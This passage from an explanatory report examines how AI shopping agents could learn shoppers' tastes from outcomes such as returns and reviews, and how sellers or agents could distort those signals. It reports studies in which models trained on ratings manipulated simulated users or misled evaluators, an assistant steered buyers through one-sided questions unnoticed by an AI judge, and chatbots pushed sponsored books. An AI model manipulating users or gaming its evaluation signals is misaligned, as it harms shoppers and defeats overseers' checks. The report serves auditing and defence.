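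These results show that manipulation can happen but don't measure how often it does. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected manipulation to be rewarded. The models are small and old by current standards, though larger ones, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether longer interactions make manipulation worse. The experiment involved no purchases or returns. Williams and colleagues cite a separate study with real people, in which models trained on evaluators' feedback learned to mislead those evaluators.

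The 2025 hindsight experiments by Liang and colleagues found the same gap between satisfaction and benefit when chatbots recommended restaurants or advised people on courses. Training a model on immediate ratings of shopping conversations also made it do worse than the original model on general tests, including one of truthfulness, so the dishonesty may not be limited to shopping. Hindsight training avoided this, but the chatbot had no influence over the simulated consequences, unlike an agent that handles Ruth's returns and asks for her ratings.

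### Why a clean signal may not stay clean

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people treat it as a target. Post-purchase outcomes may currently be better evidence than purchases partly because sellers have spent decades learning to influence what people buy, and much less time learning to influence outcomes such as how often people use what they bought. That advantage could shrink as agents become more common and sellers learn to influence these outcomes too.

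Suppose 80% of good products and 20% of poor ones have a low return rate. A low rate then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and raises the probability that a product is good from 50% to 80%. Now suppose agents start to favour products with low return rates, and the sellers of half the poor products with high rates find a way to lower them without improving the products. The share of poor products with a low rate rises from 20% to 60%, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.3. A low rate now raises the probability from 50% to only 57%, but an agent still using the old ratio would put it at 80%.

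Sellers have more reason to manipulate a signal such as the return rate when agents control more of their business. Suppose a headphone maker has had 1,000 orders and 120 returns, a rate of 12%. If friends of the company place 500 more orders with no recorded returns, the rate falls to 8%. If the maker gets the goods back privately and each sham order costs it $20 in fees and postage, the scheme costs $10,000. At a profit of $30 per genuine sale, the maker needs 334 extra sales to recover its money. That may be impossible while few people use agents, but easy if one popular agent starts recommending the headphones to everyone who asks. A signal that looks reliable in a small trial could therefore become unreliable once the agent is popular enough to make manipulation profitable.

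### What each signal costs to fake

How hard a signal is to manipulate depends largely on who holds the record. A maker that wants to fake a repeat purchase has to pay for another order, but a subscription service can get a similar effect by hiding the cancel button. The costs below are judgements, since nobody has measured all five signals on one scale.

| Signal | Who controls the record | Cheap ways to distort it | Cost to an outsider |
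|---|---|---|---|
| Return | The retailer | Make returns awkward; refund without a return | Moderate: sham orders cost fees and postage |
| Review | The shop or marketplace that publishes it | Screen out criticism; offer refunds for deleting it | Very low without a purchase; about the price of the product for a verified review |
| Complaint | Whoever receives it | Leave it unanswered; close it early | Low, unless it has to match an order |
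| Repeat purchase | The retailer or subscription service | Renew by default; obstruct cancellation | High: many accounts have to keep buying for months |
| Use | The maker, through its app | Send reminders; count brief or accidental use | High without access to the maker's data |

Ruth's own outcomes are harder for strangers to fake than outcomes pooled from many shoppers. A seller can buy 50 reviews from people in a Facebook group, but it can't easily make Ruth wear the headphones to work. The businesses she deals with directly and her agent are best placed to distort her record. The agent can place orders, answer messages and decide when to ask her opinion. Her own outcomes therefore protect her better against other people's marketing than against a bad agent.

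### Defences

The system that buys for Ruth shouldn't also judge how the purchase turned out. A separate system could check her card statement for refunds, ask her opinion of the purchase without showing the answer to the buying agent, and carry out any return she requests without trying to change her mind. Separate software won't help much if the same company rewards both systems for keeping returns low. Ideally, whoever runs the judging system would earn the same amount whatever Ruth bought or kept.

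The judge's findings also need some protection from the training process. In the booking experiment, filtering the training data stopped the lies but led to subtler steering. A developer could therefore keep some outcomes out of training and use them only for checks. For example, it could contact a random 5% of buyers after two years and ask whether their kettles still work. An agent that had learned to choose kettles that develop faults late would do well on returns but badly on this check. The developer should also read conversations in which someone asked about a return and then changed their mind, because averages can hide harmful behaviour that affects only a few users.

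Keeping a measure secret makes it harder for sellers to manipulate, and the eBay researchers opposed publishing their seller score for a similar reason. But secrecy makes it harder for an honest seller to contest a mistake, and for Ruth to check why her agent prefers one shop. Sellers can also work out much of a secret formula by changing one thing at a time and watching their sales. One compromise is to publish the kinds of evidence that count but keep the exact weights private and change them from time to time.

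The agent can also compare signals that different parties hold. It has reason to look more closely in cases like these:

- A product's star rating rises, but buyers are no more likely to order it again at full price.
- Returns fall just after a shop changes its policy, while refunds and angry messages stay level.
- Ruth returns fewer things than she used to but replaces them sooner.

Signals that agree are weaker evidence if one person could have produced them all. A paid review comes with a verified purchase and no return, so those three records should count as one piece of evidence. The shopper's bank statement and their own account of how a product has worked are better checks on the shop, because the shop controls neither.

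Finally, the agent can limit the influence of the evidence that is cheapest to fake. It might cap the combined likelihood ratio of public ratings at 1.5, however many there are. The ratings could then raise a 50% probability to 60% at most, and a seller would gain little by buying another hundred reviews. The cap would be hardest on good new products, which may have only honest early reviews in their favour. The agent could relax it as data on refunds and repeat purchases came in from its own users.

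## Testing whether the inferred preferences are right

Suppose an agent learns from returns, and its developer then tests it by checking how often customers return things. A low return rate could mean that the agent understands shoppers well, or that it favours products that are a nuisance to send back. The developer can't tell which from the returns alone, so an independent test needs evidence that the agent hasn't learned from and can't influence.

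Reading the agent's conversations isn't enough either. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example with two pairs of headphones. One is more comfortable, the other is better in some other way, and their batteries are equally good. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. Two simulated shoppers truthfully answer "comfort", and both get the comfortable pair. That pair is right for one shopper, but the other cares most about the quality the assistant never mentioned. The two transcripts are identical, so an auditor couldn't tell from them which shopper got the wrong pair.

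Li also ran a small simulation, instructing the assistant to ask one-sided questions of this kind. The sponsored product's share of recommendations rose from 40% to 70%. An AI judge checked 20 recommendations and found them all consistent with the conversation, although five were clearly worse for the simulated shopper. A milder instruction that only mentioned the platform's commercial interest had no effect.

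The next four designs run roughly from strongest to weakest.

### Changing the placement at random

A marketplace could show the sponsored headphones in the top slot to a random half of shoppers and in an ordinary position to the rest. The agent would infer each group's tastes separately. Random assignment makes the groups' tastes the same on average, so a clear gap between the two estimates must come from the placement.

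This test can also measure carry-over, which is *k* in the two-signal model. Placement shifts the choice signal by *b* and the outcome signal by *kb*, so if the top slot raises the average choice signal by 1 and the average outcome signal by 0.3, then *k* is 0.3. But the slot also changes who buys, as hidden fees did on StubHub. The comparison therefore has to include everyone in each group, even people who bought a different pair or nothing, and it requires an estimate of how well the headphones would have suited them.

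An agent that wrongly assumed everybody wants the cheapest headphones would still pass this test, because it would give the same answer for both groups. The developer should also check that the estimate changes when tastes differ, for example between people who wear glasses and people who don't. eBay's ranking experiment randomised placement on a large scale, but it tested a seller score rather than an estimate of shoppers' tastes.

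Auditors without access to a marketplace can still randomise what the agent sees. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed AI models two matched products, one of which carried a sales message. They put the message on each product equally often and showed the product with the message first in exactly half of the trials. Without this balance, a model's tendency to pick the first option could look like an effect of the message. Even with this balance, a model that always picks the first option chooses each product half the time and looks indifferent, so auditors should also report results by position.

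### Blind trials side by side

Suppose Ruth tries two pairs of headphones for three weeks. Her agent picked one pair, and an agent that learned only from purchases picked the other. Tape covers the logos, and she doesn't know the prices or which agent picked which pair. At the end she says which pair she would rather keep. She then learns the prices and answers again, since she may not think the pair she prefers is worth another $60.

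Blinding removes the influence of prestigious brands and high prices, which returns, reviews and repeat purchases may not reveal. A test with 100 shoppers can be enough. If the two agents' picks were equally good, about 50 shoppers would prefer each, and chance alone would rarely produce 61 or more in favour of one agent.

A three-week blind trial is too short to show that a battery fades after fourteen months, and few shoppers would install two fridges to compare them. Many products are also recognisable with their branding taped over. If Ruth buys fair-trade coffee on principle, hiding the label also hides what she values about it.

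Which alternative shoppers see also affects what they choose. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model shoppers who give too much weight to whichever difference stands out, price or quality. Some would choose the best product over the worst, but an assistant that ranks everything correctly shows them the best and the second best. The price gap now stands out more, so they switch to the second best and lose more in quality than they save, even though the best product has become cheaper. This result is theoretical, but it is a good reason to test what people end up owning as well as whether the assistant ranked the products correctly.

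### Asking informed shoppers to choose again

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers of ebooks choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot that ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these books were no better on average than the rest.

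On the search page, which listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one. When the chatbot was told to persuade people, 61.2% chose one. With a warning and "Sponsored" labels added, 55.5% did, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone then decided whether to keep their book or take $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. After learning which books the researchers had promoted, people decided again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group.

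Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction. But the $1 offer is a crude measure of loss. A reader who valued the promoted book at $2 and the one she would otherwise have chosen at $6 would keep either. The 5-point fall is also hard to interpret, because some people may have been annoyed at the manipulation without thinking any less of the book. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels. Nobody had yet read their chosen book when they made the second decision.

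A better version for a shopping agent would wait until people had used the product, then let them choose again from all the original options. After three months, Ruth would see the same headphones at full prices, with no paid slots, and say which pair she would buy today. Since the shoppers in the jam experiment defended choices they had never made, the test also needs a comparison group who saw only the neutral page. If 45% of Ruth's group choose the sponsored pair and 30% of the comparison group do, the original steering may still be influencing some choices. Some of the gap could also come from owners who found they liked the pair after using it.

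### Predicting outcomes held back from training

The cheapest test uses records the developer already has. The developer hides the last six months of every shopper's history and trains two agents on the rest, one mainly on purchases and the other mainly on outcomes. Both agents then predict what shoppers returned or bought again during the hidden months.

Simple accuracy would be misleading. If shoppers return 10% of their orders, an agent that always predicts "kept" is right 90% of the time without having learned anything. It is better to give each agent one item that a shopper kept and one that she returned, and ask which is which, so that guessing would score 50%.

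This design is the weakest because the hidden outcomes have the same faults as the ones used for training. If people keep cheap shirts they dislike because returning them is awkward, an agent that has learned this pattern will correctly predict that they keep the next one, even if they dislike it too. The test also covers only products that people bought. It is more convincing if the hidden outcomes differ in both kind and source. For instance, the agent could learn from a retailer's returns and then predict how often people wear their headphones, as recorded by the maker's app.

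### How many purchases a test needs

At the Korean clothing shop, customers returned about 5.5% of orders. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new agent has raised that rate to 6.5%. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a real rise of this size. The number of purchases needed in each group is approximately

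(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.055 × 0.945 + 0.065 × 0.935) / (0.065 − 0.055)² ≈ 8,800

The first bracket reflects the two standards, the second the random variation in returns, and the last the size of the difference. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

| Return rate with the old agent | Return rate with the new agent | Purchases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 6.0% | 34,000 |
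| 5.5% | 6.5% | 8,800 |
| 5.5% | 7.5% | 2,400 |
| 5.5% | 10.5% | 460 |

If Ruth makes 30 online purchases a year, she would need almost 600 years to supply enough purchases for both groups, so a test has to pool data from many shoppers. Such a test can show that a method works better on average, but not that it works better for Ruth.

Even 8,800 purchases per group may be too few, because purchases by the same person tend to have similar outcomes. If each shopper contributes ten purchases and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.05, each group needs 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many, or about 12,800. If 9% of buyers write a review, a test that needs 8,800 reviews per group needs almost 98,000 purchases per group, and it still has the selection bias.

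Developers can run a much smaller test by including only the requests where two agents would buy different products. Suppose the agents would buy the same product 80% of the time. A 1-point rise in the return rate across all purchases is then a 5-point rise among the other 20%. If the return rate for those purchases also starts at 5.5%, the test needs only 460 of them in each group, and finding 460 takes about 2,300 purchases. The developer has to run both agents on every request to know where they differ.

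A small test that finds no harm is weak evidence that there is none. With 1,000 purchases in each group, it would miss a rise from 5.5% to 6.5% more than 80% of the time. Checks on a particular kind of shopper, such as people who rarely complain, have the same problem because each kind needs its own large sample.

### What experiments on shopping agents have measured

Researchers have run many controlled experiments on what AI agents choose. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows. They randomly varied position, labels, prices, ratings and review counts, and estimated how each change would affect the chance of an agent picking a product it would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

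| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Gains an "Overall Pick" tag from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents were slightly less likely to choose sponsored products, but this gives shoppers little protection if paying for sponsorship also gets a product a better position. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

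*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with 30 people who chose between the same pairs of products. A persuasive message, such as "This product is a best seller!", changed people's choices by about 10 percentage points, and the order of the products changed them by 4. Some models' choices shifted by more than 90 points when the order, price, ratings or messages changed. An agent's sensitivity to these cues may therefore skew its choices, in addition to any steering already reflected in the shopper's history.

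*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market, which has AI agents on both sides. The customers' agents took the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. GPT-4.1, the least extreme model, chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. An agent like this would collect outcomes mostly from the sellers that replied fastest.

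In 2026, Buecheler and colleagues measured the strength of sales messages in money by raising the price of the product with the message until the model chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials across seven models, using headphones and coffee machines. Six messages looked equally strong at equal prices, because each got its product chosen at least 95% of the time. But the price increases needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or about $2 to $30 on $140 headphones.

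Describing the same return rate in two ways produced one of the strongest effects. Models would pay considerably more for a product with the line "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than for one with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". A seller could therefore steer an agent that relies on outcomes by changing how they are worded, without changing the outcomes themselves. Auditors can test for this by rewording the figures and checking whether the agent's choice changes.

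None of these experiments measured what happened after a real purchase. The experiments by Allouah and colleagues and by Cherep and colleagues ended when the agent put a product in the cart. Bansal and colleagues calculated each customer's benefit as a fixed value if the order met every requirement, minus the price. They mention refunds and reviews only as possible additions. *Iterating Toward Better Search* (2026) describes AI judges that give a shopping search top marks for its outcome if the buyer clicks on an item, adds it to the cart or expresses a strong intention to buy. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), participants rated their satisfaction with the product they had picked, but they did so in a survey about the shopping task, not after using the product.

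Some simulations include events after the purchase, but researchers or AI models invent them. In *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), simulated buyers get refunds and exchanges for problems that the researchers assigned to each product in advance. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), AI buyers rate their purchases, but the value of good and bad products is fixed beforehand. In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, a language model writes the buyer's review from a hidden description of what the buyer really wanted. Such simulations can test whether an agent learns correctly from outcomes, but not whether real outcomes reveal what people value. Even in the human study of hindsight feedback, participants were told how their purchases had turned out and did not receive a product.

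Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tracked real returns and ratings in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, which reports seven randomised experiments at a large international online retailer between September 2023 and June 2024. Each experiment included up to tens of millions of users or products. They tested the retailer's own AI tools, such as a chatbot for questions before a sale and software that wrote product descriptions, not agents that choose for shoppers. Sales rose by as much as 16.3%, and return rates and ratings did not get worse. One of the researchers worked for the retailer at the time, and two were consultants to it.

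That result is reassuring, but as with the headphones in the top slot, the return rate among buyers the tool persuaded can be much higher than the overall rate. Tests of shopping agents should therefore estimate both the overall return rate and the rate for purchases that would not have happened without the agent.

### Warning signs

Nobody can run a large randomised test every week, but routine data can show when one is needed. Most of these signs can also appear when the inferred preferences are right, so the last column lists what to check first.

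| Warning sign | What may have gone wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Returns fall while complaints rise | The agent or a shop has made returns harder | Refunds, disputed charges and changes in return policies |
| Inferred tastes track commission rates | The agent has mistaken sellers' priorities for shoppers' tastes | Whether the estimates move when only a commission changes |
| Satisfaction is high only among those who reply | Unhappy users ignore the question or leave | Answers from a random sample of non-repliers, pursued until most respond |
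| A shopper's inferred tastes change on the day of a software update | The new model reads the same record differently | Both versions' estimates from an identical record |
| The pick changes when the shortlist is in a different order | The agent favours certain positions | Repeated runs with the order shuffled |
| Confidence grows although the agent placed every recent order | It counts its own reorders as evidence | The estimate with those orders removed |
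| Shoppers with opposite outcomes get the same suggestions | The agent ignores outcomes in practice | Whether suggestions change when their outcome records are swapped |

Software updates are a risk because they can change which products a model chooses. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model switched from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top, and chose different products more often.

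A link between commissions and inferred tastes doesn't prove bias, because makers of good products may be able to afford higher commissions. A change in the commission rate is more revealing. Suppose a marketplace raises its commission on one brand of headphones from 5% to 15% in March, while the price and the product stay the same. If the agent's estimate of how well that brand suits its users rises in April, but users return the headphones as often as before and don't wear them more, the developer should find out whether the commission is influencing the agent.
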